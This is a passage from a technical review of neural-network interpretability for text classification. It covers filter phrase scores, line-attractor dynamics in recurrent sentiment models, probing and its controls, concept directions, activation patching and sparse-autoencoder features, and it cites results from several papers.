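| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 |
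| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 |

Jacovi and colleagues sorted the filter's phrases into two groups by their pattern of word scores. The larger group, 83% of the phrases, was mainly emphatic praise. The other 17% began with phrases like "go wrong". These fit a filter that counts towards "positive", because Yelp reviewers mostly write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong".

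The output layer receives nearly the same value from this filter for "overall very worth" (9.92) and "go wrong bringing" (9.90), so the filter isn't specific to one keyword. It also doesn't reliably detect praise, because its three-word window for "go wrong when" excludes the preceding word. The phrase therefore scores 7.69 in both "you can't go wrong when" and "things go wrong when", though other filters may correct the mistake. An attribution method that counted "wrong" as support for "positive" could thus be faithful to the classifier, even though most readers would consider it an error.

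The highest-scoring words in each position can also mislead. In one filter of the electronics network, the top words for the third position included "cm" and "england" along with "invaluable" and "perfect". Max-pooling usually discards a word that rarely occurs next to other high-scoring words, so the word's score has little effect and can be almost random. The filter's highest-scoring phrase in real reviews was "still working perfect", at 6.42, while combining the top word from each position gives "saves delight invaluable", at 9.0.

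Some filter positions serve to exclude words. Another filter in the electronics network gives "is surprisingly good" a score of 9.42. In "is not good", the words "is" and "good" keep their scores of 2.3 and 2.8, but "not" contributes −3.4, which leaves 1.7. The phrase then falls below the threshold, and any higher-scoring phrase in the review replaces it. The "not" therefore removes this filter's evidence in the product's favour without adding evidence against it, which has to come from another filter.

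These examples refute "one filter, one keyword" as a general rule, but it is less clear how often the rule fails. Jacovi and colleagues say that filters often respond to several families of phrases, without giving a count.

### A line through the hidden states

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) studies the hidden state as a whole, because recurrent networks have no filters to inspect and their individual units are hard to interpret. Its main example is an LSTM trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

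The trained network's hidden state was recorded after every word of 1,000 test reviews. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, showed that two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation. The states of an untrained LSTM varied along many more directions.

The next step was to find the network's fixed points, the hidden states that stay the same when the input is a vector of zeros instead of a word. If F computes the next state, a fixed point h satisfies h = F(h, 0). A search program started from many states that occurred in real reviews and adjusted each one until the difference between h and F(h, 0) was close to zero. It found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a single, slightly curved line. This line ran in the same direction as the output weights, so moving along it changes the class score.

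Researchers call such a line a line attractor because nearby states move towards it and then stay almost still. As the LSTM reads a review, words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end of the line and words such as "horrible" push it towards the other. Neutral words have little effect. The state's final position along the line largely determines the LSTM's decision.

To measure how long a push lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear formula:

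Δh(t) ≈ J_rec × Δh(t−1) + J_inp × x(t)

Here Δh is the distance from the fixed point and x(t) is the vector of the current word. The Jacobian matrices J_rec and J_inp contain the rates at which each number in the new state changes with each number in the old state and in the word's vector, respectively.

J_rec can be split into modes, patterns of activity that each shrink by a constant factor λ with every token. A mode's time constant, 1/|ln λ|, is the number of tokens after which about 37% of it remains. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and the rest less. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. After 175 tokens, 84% of a change in the slowest mode would remain, compared with 17% in a mode with a time constant of 100 and almost none in one with a time constant of 10.

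### What remains of a word

If only the slowest mode counts, the lasting effect of a word x is

r₁ × (ℓ₁ᵀ × J_inp × x)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. J_inp × x is the word's immediate effect on the hidden state. Multiplying this by the left eigenvector ℓ₁ gives a single number, positive or negative, for how much of the effect enters the slowest mode. The matching right eigenvector, r₁, is the direction in which the mode moves the state. It runs along the line of fixed points and does not depend on the word.

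A keyword's lasting effect is therefore how far it moves the state along the line, and in which direction. If "delicious" and "spotless" each move the state by 0.4, then once their other effects have faded, the position is the same whichever of them the review contained. A later "mediocre" that moves the state by −0.4 would return it to where it started.

A single score per word therefore describes nearly everything this classifier retains. This account is also relevant to whether "good" and "great" share a hidden unit, which attribution scores could not settle. Both words move the network's state along the same line, so retraining only the output weights until "good" counted as negative would probably make "great" count as negative too. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not test this prediction.

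They describe the network's main activity as counting positive and negative words, but they chose those words by taking the ones with the largest positive and negative weights in a separate bag-of-words classifier. The two groups pushed the LSTM's state in opposite directions at fixed points all along the line. This shows that the two classifiers agree about strongly weighted words, but not that the line represents the writer's opinion. A word that only cancels an advertisement, like "sponsored" in the earlier example, could push both classifiers towards "negative" and look like a complaint.

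The linear formula is also an approximation. Its error is about 10% for one word and builds up over a review, so a linearized copy of the LSTM classifies much less accurately than the original. Yet a linear classifier trained from scratch was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, which suggests that the task requires little beyond counting words. On the IMDB film reviews, bag-of-words reached 88.53% accuracy, more than any of the four types of recurrent network in the study. The same mechanism appeared across these types and three datasets, with one partial exception. This is good evidence that the mechanism is common in sentiment classification, but weaker evidence about tasks for which counting words is not enough.

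### How "not" changes the words after it

A running count does not depend on word order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports that shuffling the words of Yelp reviews lowered the accuracy of a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model.

To find out what word order contributed, the researchers first invented a small language with sentiment words worth between −2 and +2, a word like "extremely" that doubled the value of the next word, and a word like "not" that reversed the values of the next four. They trained a GRU to keep a running total. It learned to count "good" as +1 and "not good" as −1, which matches the scores from the small network used earlier to compare attribution methods.

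The sentiment words moved the state along a line, as before. "Not" pushed the state off the line for four steps, and "extremely" pushed it off for one. This displacement changes the effect of later words because J_inp depends on the current state. The same vector for "good" moves the state up by 1 from a point on the line, but down by 1 after "not" has displaced it.

In the convolutional filter, "not" lowers the phrase's score by 3.4 whether the adjective is "good" or "useful". In the GRU, it barely changes the running total but alters the effect of the next words. Deleting "not" from "not good" would raise the score for "positive" in either kind of network, so a removal score would not reveal this difference.

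Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp for real reviews. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". "Zero" and "five" also had large effects, presumably because of "zero stars" and "five stars". Other words with large effects, such as "poisoning" and "worst", are harder to see as modifiers.

A single plane accounted for 96.2% of the variation in the modifiers' sideways pushes. Words like "not" pushed the state toward one side of this plane, and words like "extremely" pushed it toward the other. After either kind of word, the state returned to the line within 5 to 10 tokens.

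The researchers then removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step. The network still added up positive and negative words, but it stopped responding to "not" and "extremely". Test accuracy fell about as much as it had after shuffling. Removing random directions made almost no difference. These results are stronger evidence than the shape of the plane because they show that the network needs these particular directions to handle context.

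A word's position in the review also matters. The GRU's starting state has the same effect as a word like "extremely", so the first words count more. The last words also count more, because part of each word's effect fades over about 50 tokens and the review ends before theirs can fade. An attribution method that gave higher scores to words at either end would describe this network correctly, even if it looked biased. But the effects on accuracy are tiny. Removing the emphasis on the first words led to 68 fewer correct test decisions, or 0.17%.

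Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built their findings into a bag-of-words classifier. They added 400 modifier words, each of which temporarily changes the weights of the words after it, and gave extra emphasis to words at both ends of the text. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, about 90% of the way to the GRU's 95.84%. Few explanations of neural networks are tested this hard, since a wrong account of the modifiers would probably not have improved accuracy. But similar accuracy does not show that the two classifiers work in the same way.

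### From a line to a triangle

With more than two classes, the network needs more than one running total. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained recurrent networks on news articles, encyclopedia entries, star ratings and texts labelled with emotions. With three separate classes, the network's hidden states filled a flat triangle, which has two dimensions. The researchers had expected three dimensions, one for each class.

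The decision depends only on which class score is highest, and adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change that. Two differences between scores are therefore enough. In general, N separate classes need N − 1 dimensions, which gives a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Other tasks produced other shapes:

| Task | Arrangement of the fixed points |
|---|---|
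| Three separate news topics | Triangle |
| Four separate news topics | Tetrahedron |
| Ratings from one to five stars | Plane |
| Several labels allowed at once | Similar to a cube, in as many dimensions as needed |

Each corner of the news triangle represents a topic. "Football" pushes the state towards the Sports corner, while most words barely move it. The push is about the same wherever the state is, so word order has little influence. A keyword's effect is again how far it moves the state, but now in two dimensions instead of one.

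Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes without looking inside a network. They counted how often each word occurred in each class of the training data, then found the main directions of variation in the table of counts. Their success suggests that the push from "football" largely reflects how often the word occurs in each class. The network need not connect football with players or matches for this account to hold. The number of dimensions also depends on regularization, a training setting that discourages large parameters, so the data alone do not determine the internal arrangement.

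### Requests to voice assistants

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied the same methods to intent detection, the task of classifying requests by what the user wants. They began with SNIPS, a dataset with nearly equal numbers of examples for each of seven intents, including playing music and asking about the weather. Most of their networks for SNIPS had 10 to 20 hidden units.

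The final hidden states formed seven compact clusters, one for each intent, and each cluster lay in nearly the same direction as the output weights for its intent. Aitken and colleagues' rule predicts six dimensions for seven classes, but many of the networks needed only four or five.

The fixed points also differed, in that the researchers found a few attractors, points to which nearby states return, instead of a continuous line or surface. One GRU had only three attractors for the seven intents, so at least four intents had no attractor of their own. The clusters show where the state is when a request ends, not where it would settle if the network kept running. Requests are short, so the network may not need to hold a position for long. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024),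 an earlier version of the study, describes a different GRU with a saddle point between each pair of attractors. A saddle point draws states in from some directions and sends them away in others.

The second dataset, ATIS, consists of requests for flight information, 73.7% of which belong to one intent. A GRU with 64 hidden units reached 93.7% accuracy but did badly on rare intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues diagnosed the failures with two measures, each ranging from −1 to 1. Separation is how distinct an intent's final states are from those of other intents. Alignment is how closely the output weights point towards the centre of that intent's final states.

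| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The network had grouped the flight-number requests quite well, but the output weights pointed in the wrong direction. It had not formed a separate group for meal requests. New output weights might be enough to fix the first problem, but fixing the second would require changes to the hidden states.

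The diagnosis is tentative, because several rows are based on fewer than ten test examples and "quantity" does poorly despite good values on both measures. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues did not retrain the output weights for flight numbers, which would have tested their explanation directly. They also did not examine how individual words move the state, so their results describe the final state for each request more than the effect of any keyword.

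Fixed-point analysis relies on a recurrent network applying the same update rule to one hidden state at every word. A transformer has no such single state, and each layer usually has its own parameters, so the analysis does not carry over directly. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo leave transformers to future work, as do Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues.

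## Looking for representations in transformer classifiers

A transformer computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. BERT turns a news article of 100 tokens into 1,200 vectors of 768 numbers each, and the effect of a keyword can spread through many of them. To find out what these vectors represent, researchers either choose a property, such as tense or sentiment, and search for it, or let a program propose properties and interpret them afterwards. Some of their methods show only that a hidden state contains certain information, while others test whether the network's output depends on that information.

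### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a network's hidden states. To find out whether a review classifier's hidden states contain the tense of a sentence, a researcher leaves the classifier unchanged, runs it on sentences labelled as past or present, and stores a hidden state h for each. The probe learns weights w and a constant b so that

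p(past) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for past sentences and close to 0 for present ones. The researcher then measures its accuracy on new sentences.

High accuracy shows that this kind of probe can extract tense from the hidden states. But the accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for parts of speech could simply memorize that "walk" is a verb, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

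Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while another scores 96% and 71%. The second has a selectivity of 25 points instead of 5, so it gives better evidence about the hidden states despite its slightly lower accuracy. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, and about as accurate.

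*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but other tests in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. Each word always has the same random label in the control task, so a hidden state that identifies the word indirectly contains its label, even though the task is based on the assumption that hidden states can't contain the labels.

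The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut could explain its score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. At the main layers, all 50 probes score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

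It also helps to probe an untrained network for comparison. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports a probing accuracy of 94% on the hidden states of a trained language model and 84% on those of the same model with random parameters. The random model's hidden states still depend on the words in the text, which is apparently enough for most of the probing tasks.

### Information that the network does not use

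Suppose a review classifier has a hidden state of two numbers, and its class score is the first number plus zero times the second:

| Review | First number | Second number | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, past tense | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Positive, present tense | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Negative, past tense | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Negative, present tense | −2 | −1 | −2 |

A probe can predict tense perfectly from the second number, although tense has no effect on the decision. Fine-tuned transformers probably also contain a lot of information that doesn't affect their decisions. BERT is pretrained to predict missing words, which requires information about tense, grammatical number and much else, and fine-tuning on sentiment puts little pressure on the network to discard it.

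Pretraining can't fully explain why probes find properties that a network's task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks trained on versions of a task that required a property, such as tense or the number of the subject, with networks trained on versions that did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both, even when the networks learned their word embeddings from scratch. A successful probe for "complaint" at the word "refund" would therefore not show whether the classifier treats the word as a complaint.

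### Concept directions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), by Been Kim and colleagues, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether the class score rises along such a direction. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" mattered when an image classifier recognized a doctor.

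The user first collects examples that contain the concept and others that do not. A linear classifier learns to separate their hidden states, which gives the concept direction v. For each input x of the class, the method then computes

S(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

where f is the class score as a function of the hidden state h. If S(x) is positive, a small step in the direction of the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this is true. In the two-number classifier, the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere and the direction for tense is (0, 1), so S is 0 for every review and tense correctly gets a TCAV score of 0.

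The TCAV score depends on the examples used to define the concept. If the past-tense examples all came from positive reviews and the present-tense ones from negative reviews, the linear classifier would separate (2, 1) from (−2, −1), and v would be about (0.89, 0.45). S would then be 0.89 for every review, and tense would get a TCAV score of 100% even though the classifier doesn't use it. The method also counts only the sign of S, so a concept can get a perfect score even if its effect on each review is tiny.

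Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on images and left text to future work. Varying a concept while keeping everything else the same is especially hard in text. Kerrigan and colleagues repeat a criticism by Yash Goyal and others that TCAV can pick out concepts that correlate with the predictions but don't cause them.

### Erasing and replacing a property

An intervention on the hidden state gives more direct evidence. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from BERT's hidden states and measure how much its predictions change. If w is the direction of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, then

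h′ = h − (w · h) × w

is the hidden state without its component in that direction. A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and continues until linear probes do no better than guessing.

In the two-number classifier, removing (0, 1) makes tense undetectable and leaves every class score unchanged. Elazar and colleagues studied questions such as whether BERT's word prediction depends on parts of speech. They found that a probe's accuracy for a property was not correlated with the property's importance for the task.

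Removing a direction can take away more information than intended. With the badly chosen direction (0.89, 0.45), the class score of a positive review in the present tense would drop from 2 to 0.8, and a researcher might conclude that the classifier uses tense. Removal can also leave some of the targeted information behind, since a network may still use information that no linear probe can find. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, working with recurrent networks, compared the effect with that of removing random directions. This comparison rules out general damage as the explanation, but not either of these errors.

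Instead of erasing information, activation patching replaces it with information from another text. The researcher runs the network on text A and stores its hidden states, then runs it on a similar text B and substitutes one of the stored states. A more selective version replaces only the component along a direction d of length 1:

h′ = h(B) + (d · (h(A) − h(B))) × d

If A is a positive review in the past tense and B is a negative one in the present tense, patching along (1, 0) changes B's hidden state from (−2, −1) to (2, −1). The class score rises from −2 to 2 and the tense stays the same. Each number now comes from a real text, but in a large network there may be no text that would produce the combination.

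### A direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used these methods to look for a direction that represents sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. They wrote film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and took the hidden states at the adjectives. They found directions in five ways, which included taking the weights of a probe and subtracting the average state for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Another method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

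In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the directions were very similar. Cosine similarity, which is 100% for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 72.6% to 99.1% between methods and was at most 2.4% with a random direction. The researchers then patched along each direction in Pythia-1.4b and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped, using new template reviews and real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2:

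| Method | Template reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Clustering (k-means) | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five directions clearly affect the output, which is stronger evidence that the model uses them than a probe's accuracy would be. But four of them flip the output on fewer than a fifth of the real reviews, which suggests that they capture only part of what the model uses. The fifth, found by DAS, does better because DAS optimizes for this effect. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit or push hidden states outside their normal range.

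The direction also reflects context. In the sentence "You never fail", the hidden state at "fail" starts on the negative side in GPT-2's early layers and moves to the positive side later. In 27 examples of negation, 78% to 100% of the negated words changed sides between the first and tenth layers, depending on the method. A single attribution score for "fail" would not show that its hidden state starts on the negative side.

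Tigges and colleagues leave open whether they found one general sentiment direction or only the main component of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) studies this question using pairs of texts that describe the same event, one positively and one negatively. It tests whether the difference between the two texts' hidden states changes when the sentiment is used differently. If the difference changes, two keywords could move the hidden state equally far along the shared direction and still have different representations.

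### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues also found sentiment in hidden states at words and punctuation marks that express none. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of the two feels about an invitation. The output depended partly on the hidden state at the comma after "John hates parties". The researchers patched in states from a version with the opposite preferences and measured the change in the gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous":

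| Hidden states replaced | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| The phrases and their commas | −75% |
| The phrases without the commas | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

The commas therefore mattered about as much as the words. For this test, the researchers kept the model's attention weights fixed so that attention could not shift away from the altered commas. When they ended the phrases with full stops and added irrelevant text afterwards, the full stops mattered more as the added text got longer. Their effect rose from 0.29 times that of the phrases, with no added text, to 1.15 times with 22 added tokens.

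Real film reviews showed the same pattern. On reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half as much. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

Looking only at a keyword's hidden state would therefore miss part of what the network does with the word. An attribution score for "hates" measures the word's total effect on the output, so it can include the influence that passes through the comma, but it doesn't show that the influence took that route. The sentiment stored at the comma doesn't justify the high scores some methods give to punctuation, because those scores concern the comma as an input, and the sentiment comes from other words.

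Pythia processes text from left to right, so a comma after a phrase is a convenient place to collect information about that phrase. A fine-tuned BERT classifier has a [CLS] token for this purpose and may use commas less, but Tigges and colleagues did not test one.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate properties without requiring someone to propose them first, as probes and patching do. An SAE is needed because networks don't seem to store each property in its own hidden unit. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Suppose a two-unit hidden state uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) for food and (0.6, −0.8) for delivery. A text about food might produce (1.2, 1.6) and a text about delivery (1.2, −1.6). The first unit is 1.2 in both cases, so its value alone cannot distinguish the topics.

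An SAE tries to recover the directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version of the equations:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc × (h − b_pre) + b_enc))

ĥ = W_dec × z + b_dec

The first equation turns the hidden state h into a much longer list of numbers z, the activations of the SAE features. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The second equation rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of directions, which are the columns of W_dec. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the activations. For the food text, an ideal SAE would give the food feature an activation of 2 and the delivery feature 0.

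Kerrigan and colleagues trained an SAE for their BERT news classifier. It expands each token's 768-number hidden state into 6,144 features, of which at most 8 are active at once. Some features are quite specific. One responds to the first number in a sports score, another to Nintendo's game consoles, and another to hostages.

The 6,144 features are too many to read through, so the tool ranks them by how the classifier classifies the texts that activate them. For instance, a user can find the features that occur most often in science articles that the classifier wrongly labels as business. The rankings show only correlations, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. The rankings also treat weak and strong activations alike, although the two can differ in meaning. One feature responds most strongly to nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations include "troops" and "threat" in articles about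 other conflicts. A feature for the Space Shuttle responds weakly to "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

The five doctoral students who tried the tool rated its usability at 79 out of 100 on average, but some doubted the SAE itself. They found some features with no clear pattern and others that did not reliably activate again on copied snippets. They also wanted to see whole articles because, when a feature occurred in many misclassified texts, a snippet was too short for them to tell whether the classifier or the human label was wrong.

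### SAEs trained for a classification task

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) modifies the SAE to find features that matter for the decision. The method, ClassifSAE, uses one hidden state per text, which for BERT is that of the special marker at the start. While the SAE learns to rebuild this state, a small classifier learns to reproduce the network's decisions from a subset of the SAE's features, so task-relevant information tends to collect in that subset. A penalty also discourages features that are active in more than 10% of the texts.

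The researchers compared ClassifSAE with four other methods on seven transformers and four tasks, extracting 20 features, or concepts, with each method. For BERT, the averages over the four tasks were:

| Method | Decisions preserved | Decisions changed by removing a concept | Similarity of its texts | Texts that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
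| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 37.6% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39.2% |
| Standard SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20.4% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 9.5% |

The first measure is how often the network still makes the same decision when the reconstruction replaces its hidden state. The second is how often decisions change when one concept is set to zero, counting only the texts that activate it. Averaging over all texts would penalize rare concepts. If a concept occurs in 1% of the texts and determines half of the decisions on them, removing it changes 50% of those decisions but only 0.5% of all decisions.

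HI-Concept's concepts have the largest effects on BERT's decisions, which Le Bail and colleagues expected because HI-Concept's training includes a proxy for this measure. ClassifSAE's concepts have the second-largest effects, and the texts they group together are more alike. On the largest model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, ClassifSAE also has a larger effect than HI-Concept (17.6% compared with 7.3%). Le Bail and colleagues conclude that existing methods face a trade-off between influence on the decision and interpretability.

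Their measure of interpretability is the average similarity between the vectors that a separate network, Sentence-BERT, produces for texts that activate the same concept. This suits topics such as cybersecurity. But a feature that reliably detected negation would be active in texts about many different subjects, so it would probably score low even if its meaning were clear.

### Attribution scores for features

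Once researchers have split a hidden state into features, they can score the features in the same way as words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether such scores are faithful. They ran film reviews through GPT-2 small and an SAE with 32,768 features, and trained probes to predict sentiment from the feature activations. A linear probe reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for a bag-of-words classifier. They then scored the features using Shapley values (SHAP), integrated gradients and gradient times input.

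To check the scores, they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. For a probe with one hidden layer, the attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but this agreement was a poor guide to faithfulness. The size of a feature's Shapley value correlated at only 0.279 with the size of its measured effect. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.157, which was not statistically significant.

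In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activation had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the AUROC was 0.792. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it was 0.520, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, and that each change is too small to detect.

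The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attribution methods, because the scores explain the probe's prediction while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words. If the probe relies on information that GPT-2 doesn't use for that choice, even perfectly faithful scores won't match the intervention results. The test still applies to anyone who trains a probe on SAE features and presents the scores as an explanation of the language model.

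### The naming problem

A feature is a number with no name attached, so a person or a language model usually names it by reading the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. As with keywords, it can be unclear whether the name describes what the network represents. If the word "refund" activates a feature that people have named "customer complaints", the texts used to name it might also fit "money", "requests" or "messages to a company", and the feature's activation value cannot be used to tell which name is right.

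Even a clear pattern can mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected the sentences that most strongly activated single units in BERT's last layer. For unit 221, the pattern depended on where the sentences came from:

| Source of the sentences | What the top examples have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | The meaning of songs |
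| Wikipedia passages for question answering | Historical events, or an opening date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object from a pocket or case |

Someone with only the Quora data could have named the unit "song meanings" with some confidence. The problem was general, as each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for units and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

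Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. Annotators also contributed, since some found patterns far more often than others.

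Some directions did have a stable relation to words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of word-unit pairs, depending on the dataset, but only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect its results, because it studies units that predict one particular next word and its example texts for each unit come from at least two collections. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a unit were most active in only one type of text.

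### Comparisons with random networks

SAEs are meant to give clearer features than single units, and automatic tests often find that language models can describe those features well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many settings, SAEs score similarly on such tests whether the transformer is trained or has random parameters. A random network still gives different hidden states to different words, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to "football", and the description "the word football" will be accurate. High scores therefore show that the features can be described accurately, but not that the network learned them.

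*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the transformer. It froze parts of the SAE, such as the feature directions, at random values during training so that they could not adapt to the data. One partly frozen SAE explained as much of the variation in the hidden states as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and only 6% less than its own fully trained counterpart. Accurate reconstruction is therefore also weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

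Some comparisons are more favourable. *SAEBench* found only slightly better descriptions for the trained transformer, but SAEs trained on it did much better at predicting known properties and at removing misleading correlations. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found little similarity between the features of a trained Pythia model and those of a randomized copy, while separate SAEs for the trained model resembled each other more. Training evidently changes the features, but the descriptions aren't a good way to detect the change.

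### How to test a name

Researchers who use SAEs can reply that a feature's name is a hypothesis they can test. Dugan and colleagues ran such a test for their detectors of machine-written text. A language model writes a description of a feature from 10 documents, then uses the description to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. The feature's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the researchers discard features that score below a chosen threshold, such as 0.7.

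This eliminates names too vague to predict anything, but the score only measures how well a name works on the training corpus. A name like "song meanings" for BERT's unit 221 could pass if all the documents were Quora questions. A stricter test would follow the advice of Bolukbasi and colleagues and use several unrelated datasets.

Dugan and colleagues also built new detectors from the features that passed. On texts similar to the training data, such a detector reached an F1 of 96.8%, compared with 98.0% for the original network. On a harder test set, the new detector scored 75.4% and the original 75.2%. The named features thus retain most of the information the original needs to make its decisions. However, a detector built from features of the underlying language model, before it was trained to detect machine-written text, reached 92.2% on the harder set. Good features for a task can therefore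 come from a network never trained on it, so a high score alone does not show that the original detector used those features.

That requires interventions such as those of Le Bail and colleagues. If setting the "hostages" feature to zero makes the news classifier stop labelling hostage stories as world news, the feature matters for those decisions. The name could still be wrong, because a feature for violent crime would have the same effect on these stories. We would expect different results from the two features on a report of a robbery without hostages, and on a sports report that says a striker is "holding the club hostage" over his contract. Measuring the feature's activation on such texts and the effect of removing it would narrow the choice, although, as with word replacements, someone has to think of the alternatives.

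Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for suggesting concepts nobody had thought of, and accept that they do worse when the concept is already known. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, probes trained on SAE features did not outperform probes trained directly on hidden states. In another with 500 concepts, simple prompting was better than SAEs both at detecting a concept and at steering a model towards it. Researchers studying keywords can reasonably use an SAE to form a hypothesis, such as that "refund" activates a feature for complaints, and then test it with a probe or patching experiment designed for complaints.

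### Asking a hidden state questions

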